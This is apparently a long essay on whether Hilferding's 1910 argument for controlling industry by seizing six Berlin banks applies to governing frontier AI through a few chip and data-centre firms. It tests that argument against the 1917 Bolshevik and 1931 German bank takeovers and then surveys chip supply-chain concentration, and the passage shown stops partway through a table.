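# Hilferding's Bank-Seizure Argument and AI Compute: Can Frontier AI Be Governed Through a Few Firms?

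## Hilferding's argument and how it would apply to AI compute

Rudolf Hilferding (1877–1941) was an Austrian-born Marxist economist and the chief theorist of Germany's Social Democratic Party in the 1920s. He moved to Berlin in 1906 to teach economics at the party's training school, and later served twice as German finance minister, in 1923 and from 1928 to 1929. He fled Germany in 1933 because he was a Jew and a prominent socialist, and he died in Gestapo custody in Paris.

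Hilferding's reputation as an economist rests mainly on *Finance Capital* (1910), a book about the merging of banks and large-scale industry. In it, he argued that a workers' government could gain control of the most important parts of German industry by taking over six large Berlin banks. The government could leave peasant farms and small businesses alone, because they already depended on the big industries.

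Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also depends on a small number of large firms. These firms design and manufacture the chips and own the data centres used to train and run the models. "Compute" usually refers to these chips and data centres and to the amount of calculation they perform. If Hilferding's reasoning carries over, a government could govern frontier AI by controlling a handful of compute suppliers, without detailed rules for every company that builds or uses a model. But he was writing about coal, steel and railways, so whether his reasoning carries over depends on what it assumes.

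### The banks' hold on industry

In Hilferding's account, German industry used savers' deposits, which industrialists could get only through the banks. He called bank capital invested in industry "finance capital." Because industry could not do without this money, the banks that controlled it had power over industry.

Part of that power came from credit, and it depended on the length of the loan. A manufacturer who borrows to buy raw materials can repay the bank when he sells the goods, then try another lender next time. If he borrows to build a blast furnace, he recovers the money over many years and cannot leave his bank in the meantime. In such a relationship, Hilferding wrote, "the bank is the more powerful party". The bank has ready money, while the manufacturer's capital is tied up in a furnace and unsold iron, and he may need another loan to escape bankruptcy if prices fall.

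A capitalist also could not easily refuse to borrow. Hilferding gives the example of one who has 1,000,000 marks and earns 300,000 on it, a return of 30 per cent. If he borrows a second million at 5 per cent, he earns 600,000 marks, pays 50,000 in interest and keeps 550,000. He can also undercut a rival who does not borrow. Competition therefore pushed firms into debt. The banks had years of lending at stake, so they watched their customers' accounts and wanted each firm to deal with a single bank. Hilferding allowed for an exception when a bank has lent too much to one firm. The bank's survival may then depend on the firm's, in which case it has to give the firm whatever it needs.

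Shares also carry votes, so owning half of them is enough to control a company. Hilferding thought a third or a quarter was often enough in practice. A chain of companies lets a capitalist control more capital with the same money. In Hilferding's example, a capitalist owns 5 million of the 9 million in shares of company A. Company A founds company B with 30 million in shares and keeps 16 million of these, which it pays for by selling 16 million in non-voting bonds. His 5 million now gives him control of two companies with a combined share capital of 39 million.

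Banks were well placed to do this because they issued new companies' shares. They used their holdings to put their own people on company boards, partly to make sure that they would also handle the companies' later share issues. Hilferding reprints a count of the board seats that six large Berlin banks held in 1903. Deutsche Bank had 221, Dresdner Bank 133, the Schaaffhausen bank 130, the Darmstädter Bank 101, the Diskontogesellschaft 92 and the Berliner Handelsgesellschaft 74, for a total of 751.

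A board seat may give a bank less control than it seems to. In a footnote, Hilferding quotes the chairman of a Berlin electricity company, who told a shareholders' meeting that no board could follow the business of a large firm in detail even for a day, and that it could only issue general directives. Hilferding himself thought that the owners of the banks and the owners of industry were increasingly the same people, not that bankers gave orders to captive industrialists. He also noted that English industry depended less on banks because English savers bought industrial shares directly. We can use the takeovers of 1917 and 1931 to examine how far banks really controlled industry.

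### What the six banks would give the state

In chapter 25 Hilferding explains how a socialist government could use this system. Finance capital has already brought the key branches of production under the control of a few large associations, so a state that seizes finance capital controls those branches at once, without expropriating thousands of factories one by one. He lists coal mining, iron and steel, machine tools, electricity, chemicals and transport. Every other industry buys from these branches or ships through them, so whoever runs them can decide how much raw material the other industries receive and how their products travel.

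Hilferding writes that, already in 1910, a state that took over six large Berlin banks would control the chief branches of big industry. His promise is fairly modest. The seizure would "greatly facilitate the initial phases of socialist policy", in a transition period when capitalist accounting might still be useful. In an earlier chapter he had gone further and imagined a single bank, or group of banks, with control over all social production. He attached a footnote to that sentence quoting Marx, who warned against socialist "illusions" about the "miraculous power" of banking.

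The last step in the argument concerns peasants and small businesses. Hilferding thought that expropriating them would be slow and politically dangerous. He also thought it unnecessary, since a state that held large-scale industry would have "indirectly socialized" the small producers who depended on it. For example, a workshop that makes ploughs would buy its steel and coal from state-run firms and send the ploughs out by rail. The state could strongly influence how many ploughs the workshop makes without owning it or writing rules for it. It is less clear how control of steel would determine how the owner treats his apprentices, and Hilferding does not discuss such questions.

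### The six conditions

Hilferding never lists his premises. Pulled apart, the argument has six:

1. The firms are few (concentration). A government can take over six banks in a way that it cannot take over six thousand.
2. Holding the firms gives real control of the key branches (command). In 1910 this had to work through loans, shares and board seats.
3. Everyone else needs what those branches supply (dependence).
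4. The state can reach the firms (jurisdiction).
5. The state can keep the firms running once it has hold of them (operability).
6. The firms do not control the state (independence).

Hilferding argues at length for the first three. He says almost nothing about operability beyond the remark about accounting, although a seized bank is of little use as an instrument if it stops lending. He raises the difficulties with jurisdiction and independence himself.

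The first limit Hilferding lists is national borders. States divide the world market into separate economic territories, and international cartels overcome this division only partly and with great difficulty. He thought protective tariffs were deepening the division. His example avoids this problem because the banks and the government are in the same city. He also names two other limits, agricultural rents and policies that keep small and medium firms alive, which slow concentration.

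Independence is the harder condition to meet. "Economic power also means political power," Hilferding wrote, and the more concentrated the economy, the more completely its magnates control the state. This looks like a serious problem for the plan, because as firms become fewer, they become easier to seize but the government becomes less likely to want to seize them. Hilferding's solution was to replace the government first, so that the banks would be taken by "the state conquered by the working class".

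Regulators in Washington, Brussels or Beijing did not gain their power through such a conquest. Hilferding did not extend his argument to them and might well have rejected the extension. It gives control to the kind of state he believed the magnates already owned. It also replaces his aim, the end of capitalism, with narrower ones such as making a technology safe or keeping it from a rival country. The change in the kind of state matters more than the change in aim, because it removes the only support he gave for the sixth condition.

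### What a frontier model runs on

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the network's design, assemble data, much of it text from the internet, and train the network on that data. In a language model, the network predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights. This process repeats an enormous number of times across thousands of chips working together. Further training makes the model more useful. After the developer deploys the model, each answer it gives to a user takes more computation.

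*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people as the four inputs to AI development. (Five of the paper's nineteen authors were then at OpenAI.) Compute stands out because developers have reliably got better models by using more of it. The amount used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months, and grew by a factor of about 350 million in the thirteen years before the paper. Developers also spend heavily on it. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites a press report that OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

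No single firm supplies compute from start to finish. Nvidia designs most AI chips and Google designs its own, but both rely on the Taiwanese firm TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. The chips also need very fast memory close by, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three suppliers. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory in one unit. Packaging was once a routine finishing job, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) ranks it with chip design as something that determines speed and power use.

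The finished chips go into data centres. The largest owners, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run large clouds in China. Many AI developers own no large data centre and rent computing power from one of these companies.

### Why compute looks easier to govern than data or talent

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

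A big training cluster is hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced one with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. Satellites can usually find a site like that, though a determined owner might put it underground. But finding out which model is running inside requires the owner's cooperation.

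Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Published ideas are different. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is also easy to count. An official can add up the chips in a building and look up how many operations per second each one performs. Analysts often convert a mixed stock of hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity, but there is no comparable unit for talent.

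A few firms dominate several steps of the supply chain, and newcomers cannot catch up quickly. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and every other input lower. They consider a finished model a poor target because people can copy it and run the copies on fairly little hardware, which is largely why they want oversight to begin during training.

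The four properties address about half of Hilferding's conditions. A concentrated supply chain is his first condition. Excludability gives a supplier something like command, and the importance of compute to AI progress is a reason to think AI developers depend on it. None of this establishes whether the firms are within a government's reach, whether the government could keep them running, or how much influence they have over it. Sastry and colleagues do warn that controlling compute could centralise power, and they disagree among themselves about which policies would be desirable.

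### Counting how few is few

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one firm's share in per cent. If three firms have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1 per cent each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 in the three-firm example.

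Akimitsu notes that American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Six equal banks sharing an entire market would score about 1,667. A market can therefore fall below the threshold and still have few enough firms for a government to deal with each one directly. The threshold is meant for judging mergers, which is a different task from seizing or commanding firms.

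The index also depends on how one defines the market, and economists have long warned against inferring market power directly from it. It does not measure dependence, because one firm may have all the sales of a product that buyers could easily replace.

A producer that can withstand a higher price for an input may still depend on its supply. If an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 1 per cent, which most producers can absorb. But losing the input stops production if there is no substitute. Akimitsu's favourite example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of the cost of the chips that need it. A chokepoint firm is a supplier whose product others need and cannot soon get elsewhere.

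### Ways of using the hold

Seizure is the most drastic thing a government can do to a firm. It can also order a named firm to do something or to stop. It can require a licence for an activity such as exporting chips, and officials often attach conditions to the licence. Or it can buy or demand a shareholding, which makes it a part-owner with votes and perhaps a board seat, much like Hilferding's banks.

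All of these are forms of targeted control, in which the state acts on a few named firms. Broad regulation applies to every firm or activity that fits a legal definition, including companies that do not exist yet.

It also matters whether the government wants the firm to withhold an input to stop an activity (denial) or to control what people produce with it (direction). The American export rules of October 2022, which barred selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, were an attempt at denial. Reserving part of a country's data centres for medical research would be direction. Direction is similar to what Sastry and colleagues call "allocation", the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom.

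Denial requires much less of a state than direction does. The state needs control over only one supplier, at a step nobody can get around, and denial still works if that supplier shuts down entirely. Direction requires a supplier that keeps producing and officials who know what they want from it. A government can take a middle course by promising chips to developers who submit to safety tests and refusing them to the rest. Hilferding clearly wanted direction, since he meant the workers' state to keep the coal mines open.

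### The argument restated for compute

Applied to compute, Hilferding's argument starts from the fact that a few firms design, manufacture and house the chips behind frontier AI. A state that controls those firms controls how much compute each developer gets, and on what terms. No developer can train a frontier model, or serve it to millions of users, without that compute. Many more businesses build products on frontier models, and they depend on the developers. The state can therefore govern those businesses without controlling them directly, through what they are supplied, as it would have governed the plough-maker.

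| Condition | Berlin, 1910 | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Six large banks | A few chip designers, fabricators, equipment makers and hyperscalers |
| Command | Loans, shares and board seats | Power over who may buy chips or rent data-centre capacity |
| Dependence | Other industries need coal, steel, machines, power and transport | Developers need chips and data centres, and other businesses need the models |
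| Jurisdiction | Banks and government in one city | Key suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea |
| Operability | Banks keep lending and keep their books | Chip plants and data centres keep working under state control |
| Independence | The working class has already conquered the state | Existing governments can act against the firms' wishes |

The second row leaves out a difference in how the control works. Hilferding's banks held claims on the companies that mined coal, and his argument depends on those claims amounting to control. A chip fabricator's power over its customers comes from the goods it supplies. IAPS compares compute with oil and with steel-making capacity, which puts the chip firms closer to Hilferding's mines and railways than to his banks. A state that took over the chip firms would control production directly instead of through a bank, but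 it would lack the say that a bank's board seat was meant to provide in what the customer does after delivery.

Some hyperscalers are more like Hilferding's banks. Sastry and colleagues reported that by 2024 most major developers of large models belonged to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, or had a computing partnership with one of them.

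## Bank takeovers in Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1931

Two governments took control of their countries' big banks within twenty-five years of Hilferding's book. The Bolsheviks seized the Russian banks in 1917 to run the economy with them. The German government acquired its bank shares after the crash of 1931, largely because nobody else would put up the money. Neither government followed Hilferding's plan closely, but both had to deal with problems he had not addressed. A state that seizes a bank gets only the power the bank already had, so we should first ask how much power that was.

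### The evidence for bank control

Much of the evidence comes from two German books. Otto Jeidels published a study of the big banks and the iron industry in 1905. The banker Jacob Riesser wrote a long survey of the big banks, which was in its third edition by 1910. The Bolshevik leader Vladimir Lenin copied extracts from both books into his notebooks and used them in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*, which he wrote in 1916.

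The 751 board seats in Hilferding's book match Jeidels's figures. German companies have two boards, a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. According to Lenin's extracts from Jeidels, on the Marxists Internet Archive, the six banks' own directors held 344 of the 751 supervisory seats, and members of the banks' supervisory boards held the other 407. Some of those members were industrialists or former officials who may not have been acting for the bank. In 289 cases a bank held the chairmanship or had more than two members on the board. Lenin wrote of 751 companies, but that total would count a company twice if two banks had people on its board.

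Riesser's lists have the same problem. In Lenin's *Notebook “θ”*, the companies with representatives of eight large banks on their boards add up to 698. Trade, insurance, transport and foreign companies account for 340 of these, which leaves 358. In *The History of Corporate Ownership and Control in Germany*, the economic historian Fohlin (2005) counted 171 industrial firms on Riesser's list of companies with directors from the great banks, less than 5 per cent of the joint-stock companies in the same industries. Much of the gap between 358 and 171 probably comes from firms that were counted more than once because several banks had representatives on their boards.

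Bank deposits were concentrated too. Lenin reports that nine big Berlin banks held 47 per cent of them in 1907–08 and 49 per cent in 1912–13. He also cites the economist Schulze-Gaevernitz's estimate that these nine and the smaller banks attached to them controlled about 83 per cent of German bank capital at the end of 1909.

These percentages leave out the savings banks. Another table in Lenin's chapter puts German deposits in 1908 at 7.1 billion marks in banks, 2.2 billion in credit societies and 13.9 billion in savings banks. If the nine Berlin banks had 47 per cent of the 7.1 billion, they held about 3.3 billion marks out of 23.2 billion, or one-seventh of the country's deposits. Lenin argued that the same magnates controlled the savings banks' money "in the final analysis", but he gave no figures for this. The one-seventh share fits poorly with Hilferding's argument that the banks' power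 came from their hold on savings.

Jeidels did find banks using their power. The Schaaffhausen bank bought a majority of the shares in the steel company Phoenix and pushed through its entry into the Steelworks Association, a cartel. Dresdner Bank obtained two seats on the board of the Laurahütte iron and steel works and got what it wanted there. Around the crisis of 1900, banks hastened the ruin of the electrical firms that most needed capital by refusing to help them.

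A bank could put a weak customer out of business, and it could force a decision on a company if it was willing to buy the votes, but running an industry takes more than that. According to Jeidels, older bank directors thought their banks should stay out of production, while most of the younger ones thought intervention was necessary. They agreed only that the new activities had "neither firm principles nor a concrete aim". A government that seized these banks in 1905 would have found bank representatives on the boards of hundreds of companies, but no plan for using them.

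### What later historians found

Historians cannot simply look up who owned German companies before 1914. Most firms issued bearer shares, which belonged to whoever held the paper, and they treated the names of shareholders as private. Historians in this debate therefore rely heavily on board seats. De Boer (1998), in *Finance capital in the Weimar Republic*, used them as the evidence for judging Hilferding's view in the 1920s, and Fohlin used them for the years when Hilferding was writing.

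Fohlin's data cover non-financial joint-stock companies between 1895 and 1912, with 5,107 observations, each of one firm in one year. A bank director sat on the supervisory board in 53 per cent of observations. This supports Hilferding less strongly than it appears to, because many of these directors were private bankers or came from provincial banks. The nine "great banks", which included all six of Hilferding's, had a director on the board in only 12 per cent of observations and supplied the chairman in less than 2.5 per cent. Fohlin estimates that great-bank directors chaired fewer than 100 non-financial firms in Germany during the last two decades before the First World War.

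These percentages count a small brewery and a giant steelworks equally, but Hilferding's argument depends only on the largest firms. In 1904 about 400 of the 4,740 joint-stock companies had nearly two-thirds of all share capital. Fohlin also found that larger firms were much more likely to have a great-bank director on the board, so the 12 per cent may have had much more than 12 per cent of the capital. Her count refutes the claim that six banks dominated German industry in general, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they had a foothold in coal and steel.

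Her evidence on shareholdings is harder to rebut. Corporate securities generally made up 7 to 8 per cent of the great banks' assets and never more than 11 per cent. Part of this was stock that the banks had agreed to sell to the public but had not yet sold. At the Darmstädter Bank, industrial shares came to less than 1 per cent of assets for most of the 1880s and 1890s. Banks did understate their holdings, as Riesser admitted, because investors took large holdings of unsold shares as a sign of trouble. But if banks hid their shares for that reason, they were probably not accumulating them to run industry.

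A bank could also vote with shares it did not own, because customers often left their shares with the bank and let it vote on their behalf. Fohlin's earlier article, *Universal banking networks in pre-war Germany* (1997), found provisional evidence that these proxy votes did a lot to build the network of shared directors. It also found that loose ties between banks and firms were common but direct, exclusive ones were rare. If most firms had several banks, a firm that disliked one bank's advice could take its business to another.

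Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Universal Banks and German Industrialization*, object more simply that the banks had a special relationship only with joint-stock companies, while the vast majority of Germany's industrial capital before 1914 belonged to other kinds of firms. They also point out that the German states did more than the banks to finance railways. Transport was on Hilferding's list of key branches, but Prussia, the largest German state, already ran its own railways and did not need to seize a bank to control them.

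The Phoenix case also doesn't clearly show a bank in command. The historian Volker Wellhöner, cited by Fohlin, found that the bankers on Phoenix's board gave way when other firms in the Steelworks Association, led by the industrialist August Thyssen, pressured them. In his account, Phoenix's competitors used the bank to force the company into the cartel, whereas Jeidels had attributed the pressure to the bank itself. A state that owned the Schaaffhausen bank could have refused to help Thyssen, but owning the bank would not have given it control over him.

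Banks were at the centre of Germany's network of shared directors. Windolf (2014), in *The Corporate Network in Germany 1896*, mapped this network among several hundred of the largest German firms in selected years. In 1914 the average bank in the sample had 5.7 links through its own executives to the boards of non-financial firms, and 0.8 links through industrial executives who sat on its board. By 1928 the figures were 8.3 and 2.1. Windolf cites earlier American researchers who warned that a central position does not prove dominance. A banker might sit on a firm's board to give orders, or because he was worried about a large loan he had made to it.

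A comparison with the United States supports the same conclusion. Kobrak and Fear argue in *Banks on Board* that before 1914 American banks had more power over companies than German banks did, despite stricter rules, because frequent panics and bankruptcies gave them more chances to intervene. If they are right, banks' control over companies rises and falls with financial distress, and a state that took over the banks in ordinary years could not count on gaining that control.

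Board seats gave the banks information, a chance to state their views and occasionally a deciding vote, but generally not control. The second of Hilferding's six conditions is therefore in doubt for the country and period he knew best.

### Lenin's ready-made apparatus

Lenin relied on the condition more heavily than Hilferding. In *Imperialism* he argued that a bank that handles many firms' accounts can first find out their exact financial position, then control them by widening or restricting their credit, and finally "entirely determine their fate". He quoted Marx's remark that the banking system has the form of "universal book-keeping" for a whole society, but only the form. If the form already existed, a revolution might need only to change who ran the banks.

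In the autumn of 1917, Lenin argued in *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?* that socialism would be impossible without the big banks, and that workers could take them over ready-made from capitalism. He claimed that a single state bank with branches everywhere would supply about nine-tenths of the machinery a socialist economy needed. In an earlier article, quoted in a Soviet party text on the Marxists Internet Archive, he promised "enormous" advantages, particularly for peasants and small industrialists, and assumed that the state might keep the existing number of bank employees.

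This is recognisably Hilferding's argument. Hilferding wanted the banks as a way to control coal and steel, but Lenin also wanted to use their clerks and ledgers to count and distribute goods. His version therefore depended much more on whether the clerks would turn up for work.

### The strike at the State Bank

The Bolsheviks seized the State Bank in Petrograd, then the capital, on 7 November 1917 (25 October in the calendar Russia then used), the day they took power. The bank's managers refused to recognise the new government or pay it the ten million roubles it demanded. Valerian Obolenskii-Osinskii, a Bolshevik economist who became the bank's commissar, described what followed in *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (1918). He wrote the account for a Soviet newspaper a year later and had good reason to present the takeover as a success, which makes his admissions more believable.

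The government first sent soldiers and sailors, with a band. The guards and junior employees had supported the Bolsheviks but now thought the bank was about to be looted, and the soldiers had to withdraw. The government then dismissed the manager and tried a decree that would satisfy the bank's rules. Two senior officials who had recommended this approach the day before refused to carry it out. The next morning all but four or five of the officials were on strike.

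Obolenskii-Osinskii's group included people who had read about banking and, a little later, some who had worked in private banks. None of them knew the State Bank's procedures, how many vaults it had or who kept the keys. They borrowed book-keepers from workers' organisations and hospital insurance boards, and had sailors fetch the officials responsible for the keys, who handed them over under threat of arrest. When Lenin was shown the keys, he said that he wanted money.

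Less than a week after removing the manager, the new commissars paid out five million roubles, but they needed the co-operation of accountants who had stayed at work out of professional duty. The accountants grumbled throughout the payment, and armed soldiers eventually lined up beside the table to quiet them. Later that day, the commissars let the accountants elect two cashiers to see where the money went.

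So the government got its money. But directing industry through credit is harder than opening a vault. Someone has to judge which factories should get loans and track how they use the money, and soldiers could not help much with that.

The government seized the private banks next. On 27 December armed detachments occupied every bank and credit institution in Petrograd, according to the editors of Lenin's speech of the same day. They add that the bankers' resistance had led the government to speed up its plans. The Central Executive Committee's *Nationalization of Banks* (1917) made banking a state monopoly and merged all private joint-stock banks into the State Bank. The decree promised to protect small depositors.

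Lenin's own draft set out how the banks could be used for control. The wealthy would have to keep all their money in the State Bank or savings banks, and could withdraw at most 100 to 125 roubles a week for living expenses. A business could withdraw money for production only with a certificate from the workers' committees that supervised it. In theory this was tight control over every firm, but it depended on businesses using their bank accounts and on someone at the bank checking the certificates.

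In spring 1918 the government was still trying to find out what it had taken over. Lenin's *Theses on Banking Policy*, which he drew up at meetings with bank employees in March and April, called for a report on what the state had received in the private banks. The theses also called for an ultimatum to the former staff, whose work Lenin had in effect expected to inherit, to put the accounts in order.

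### From the banks to the factories

The government's later seizure of the factories suggests that holding the banks was not enough. For some months it left many factories with their owners. The New Republic's *Soviet Industrial Organization* describes boards on which capitalists could hold up to a third of the places, and owners who had lost all their privileges but still took the blame when things went wrong. On 28 June 1918 the government ordered the nationalisation of larger plants, with a capital of at least half a million roubles. Under War Communism, the emergency system of the civil war years, it nationalised all industry and trade without compensation, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

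By then the government had taken over thousands of firms, which Hilferding's plan was supposed to make unnecessary. Small producers did not comply either. Russian industry had little to sell to peasants, and the money offered for their grain was losing its value. Peasants could keep their grain instead of selling it, and in 1918 the government began sending armed detachments to take it.

Credit and money broke down together. The government covered its spending by printing notes, and nationalised factories drew their funds from the state budget, so a lending bank had little to decide. *Banking in the Soviet Union* records that in January 1920 the government abolished the State Bank, which it had renamed the People's Bank. Yuri Larin, a Bolshevik economist, saw the decline of money as progress. In *Economic Reconstruction in Soviet Russia at the End of February 1919*, Larin (1919) wrote that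 prices had nearly tripled since the revolution began and that the falling value of money went "hand in hand" with better economic organisation. But if factories no longer needed money, the state could not control them through their bank accounts, and Lenin's ready-made apparatus no longer had a function.

We cannot attribute all of this to the bank seizure, because Russia had been at war since 1914 and civil war spread during 1918. Harrison and Markevich, in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, find that the economy declined during the First World War about as much as other continental economies under similar pressure, and that the civil war did by far the greater damage. A government that had seized the banks in peacetime might have kept them lending. The staff strike is better evidence against the plan, because it was a reaction to the seizure itself and began within weeks, before the worst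 of the fighting.

The Soviet Union eventually built something like Lenin's single bank. *Money, Financial Flows, and Credit in the Soviet Union* (Garvy, 1977) dates it to the credit reforms of 1930–1932. Planners set production targets in physical quantities, and the bank supplied each enterprise with the money and credit that the plan required. The state could use payments to check on enterprises. But enterprises needed allocations of goods as well as money, so one with roubles but no steel allocation could not buy steel. The bank kept the books for an economy that the state already owned and commanded by other means, whereas Hilferding had hoped to use the banks to gain control of industry.

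### Germany's unplanned takeover

Germany had its own revolution in November 1918, which brought Hilferding's fellow socialists to power. He joined a government commission on socialisation, and in February 1919 he was part of the majority that recommended public ownership of the coal mines. The government did not carry this out. Hilferding had listed the mines among the key branches in 1910, but the majority proposed taking them over directly rather than through the banks.

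Meanwhile, industrial firms were forming groups large enough to do without bankers' guidance. Fohlin notes that by 1927 nearly all of the hundred largest industrial enterprises belonged to or formed such a group. Hilferding noticed the change. According to a 2022 article in Phenomenal World, he cited Carl Duisberg, who chaired the supervisory board of the chemical company IG Farben and headed the national industrialists' federation, as a sign of the chemical industry's leading position.

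Banks still held many board seats. Jacob Goldschmidt, who ran the Darmstädter und Nationalbank, or Danatbank, held 47 positions in Windolf's 1928 sample, more than anyone else in Germany. Nordwolle, a wool company in Bremen, was one of the bank's large borrowers. Its chief executive, Carl Lahusen, sat on the Danatbank's supervisory board and had falsified Nordwolle's balance sheet to get a large loan from the bank. Despite his connections, Goldschmidt did not find out in time. Nordwolle was the kind of oversized borrower for which Hilferding had made an exception, and it helped bring down the Danatbank.

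The banks had also borrowed heavily from foreigners, who could ask for their money back at short notice. Many did so after Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, got into trouble in May 1931. As Nordwolle's losses became known, withdrawals increased and the Reichsbank, the German central bank, ran short of gold and foreign currency. The Danatbank closed on 13 July. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from the other banks, and the government shut them all for the next two days. It guaranteed the Danatbank's deposits and then put public money into the large banks to keep them from failing.

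In return it received shares. After a reorganisation in early 1932, the state and the Reichsbank's subsidiary together held roughly 90 per cent of Dresdner Bank, which had absorbed the Danatbank. They also held about 70 per cent of Commerzbank and over a third of Deutsche Bank. By then, mergers had combined five of Hilferding's six banks into Dresdner and Deutsche, leaving only the Berliner Handelsgesellschaft separate. In trying to prevent a collapse, a German government had come closer to owning the six Berlin banks than any socialist had brought it.

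The German government did not use the banks it had taken over as Hilferding had proposed. It wanted solvent banks, so it wrote off losses, changed some of the managers and left ordinary lending decisions to bankers. The banks' directors held seats across industry, and one of the state's first acts was to limit those seats. An emergency decree of September 1931, which dealt with both company law and bank supervision, barred any person from holding more than twenty supervisory board seats. Windolf finds that the fifteen best-connected directors held an average of 23.8 seats each in 1928 and 18.3 in 1934. He attributes the thinning of the network partly to this limit and partly to the Nazis, who drove Jewish directors from their posts after 1933.

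In 1932 the German government acquired a hold on heavy industry by buying a large block of shares in the Gelsenkirchen mining company from the industrialist Friedrich Flick, at well above the market price. The block sat at the top of a chain of holdings like the one in Hilferding's example of companies A and B, and it gave the government control over Vereinigte Stahlwerke, the country's largest steel producer. This purchase too was mainly a rescue, but it would have been strange to spend so much if the government's bank shares had already given it control of steel.

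The Nazi government sold the bank shares back to private owners, finishing in 1937. Fohlin notes that the Nazis promoted private ownership while centralising control in crucial industries. From 1934 they rationed foreign currency and raw material imports, and from 1936 they imposed wider controls to prepare for war. A factory owner who could not get rubber or copper without a permit had to heed the government, whoever owned his bank. Controlling supplies in this way is much closer to Hilferding's example of the plough-maker, who needs steel, than to what he says about bankers, and it is also closer to what a government can do with chips.

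In Germany, general rules replaced state shareholding in the banks. A 1934 banking law put the whole sector under supervision. *Breaking the Banks*, a history of German bank supervision, traces that law to a debate among officials that began before the First World War, and argues that neither the 1931 crisis nor the Nazi seizure of power explains it alone. The state held the shares for about six years, and the supervisory system remained after it sold them.

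The German state hardly tried to direct industry through its banks, so this case does not show that doing so was impossible. Many firms badly needed credit in the slump, and a government with a plan might have offered it to some and refused it to others. But the governments that held the bank shares did not want to socialise industry, and they wanted the support of the owners they would have had to confront.

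### How the six conditions fared

| Condition | Russia, 1917–1918 | Germany, 1931–1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Held: troops could occupy Petrograd's banks in a day | Held: three large banks came under full or partial state ownership |
| Command | Failed: the government took the factories too | Doubtful, and barely tried |
| Dependence | Partial: peasants could keep back their grain | Partial: weak firms needed credit more than the large groups did |
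| Jurisdiction | Held where the Bolsheviks ruled | Held for the banks, but not for their foreign lenders |
| Operability | Failed: officials went on strike and credit broke down | Held, with public money and existing managers |
| Independence | Held: the revolution had removed the owners from power | Weak: the state rescued the banks and then sold them back |

In both countries, the government's independence from the bankers conflicted with its ability to run the banks. The Bolsheviks owed the bankers nothing and could seize whatever they liked, but the people who knew how to run the State Bank regarded them as enemies and walked out. German officials kept the staff working partly because nobody there thought a revolution was under way. Hilferding's plan needed a government hostile enough to take the banks from their owners, and bank employees willing to keep working for that government.

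## Chip fabricators and their equipment suppliers

The banks of Petrograd and Berlin were each within reach of one government, but the firms that make AI chips and chipmaking equipment are spread across the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Several of these firms are harder to replace than any Berlin bank was, so Hilferding's conditions of concentration and dependence are fairly easy to meet. The conditions of jurisdiction and operability are much harder to meet.

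### From a design to a working chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia use specialised software to design a processor, laying out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to a chip fabricator, usually TSMC.

TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds the chip on it in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath or add new material. TSMC repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, and a batch of wafers takes months to finish.

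The finest patterns need light with a very short wavelength. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines produce it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, then guide it with mirrors because a glass lens would absorb it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. ASML makes these too, but in DUV it has two Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Its manufacturers include the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. Before Nvidia can sell the finished product, TSMC packages it by mounting the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base.

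A stoppage at any of these steps delays the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the chain with the nuclear industry, where governments have restricted exports of sensitive equipment for decades. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one, two or three manufacturers, while each of the nuclear goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

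### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu compiled figures for most of these steps and, where the data allowed, calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Market-research estimate |
| AI processors | One firm, about 86% | n.a. | Analysts' estimate |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | n.a. | Analysts' estimate |
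| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | Five firms, 70% | n.a. | Market-research estimate |
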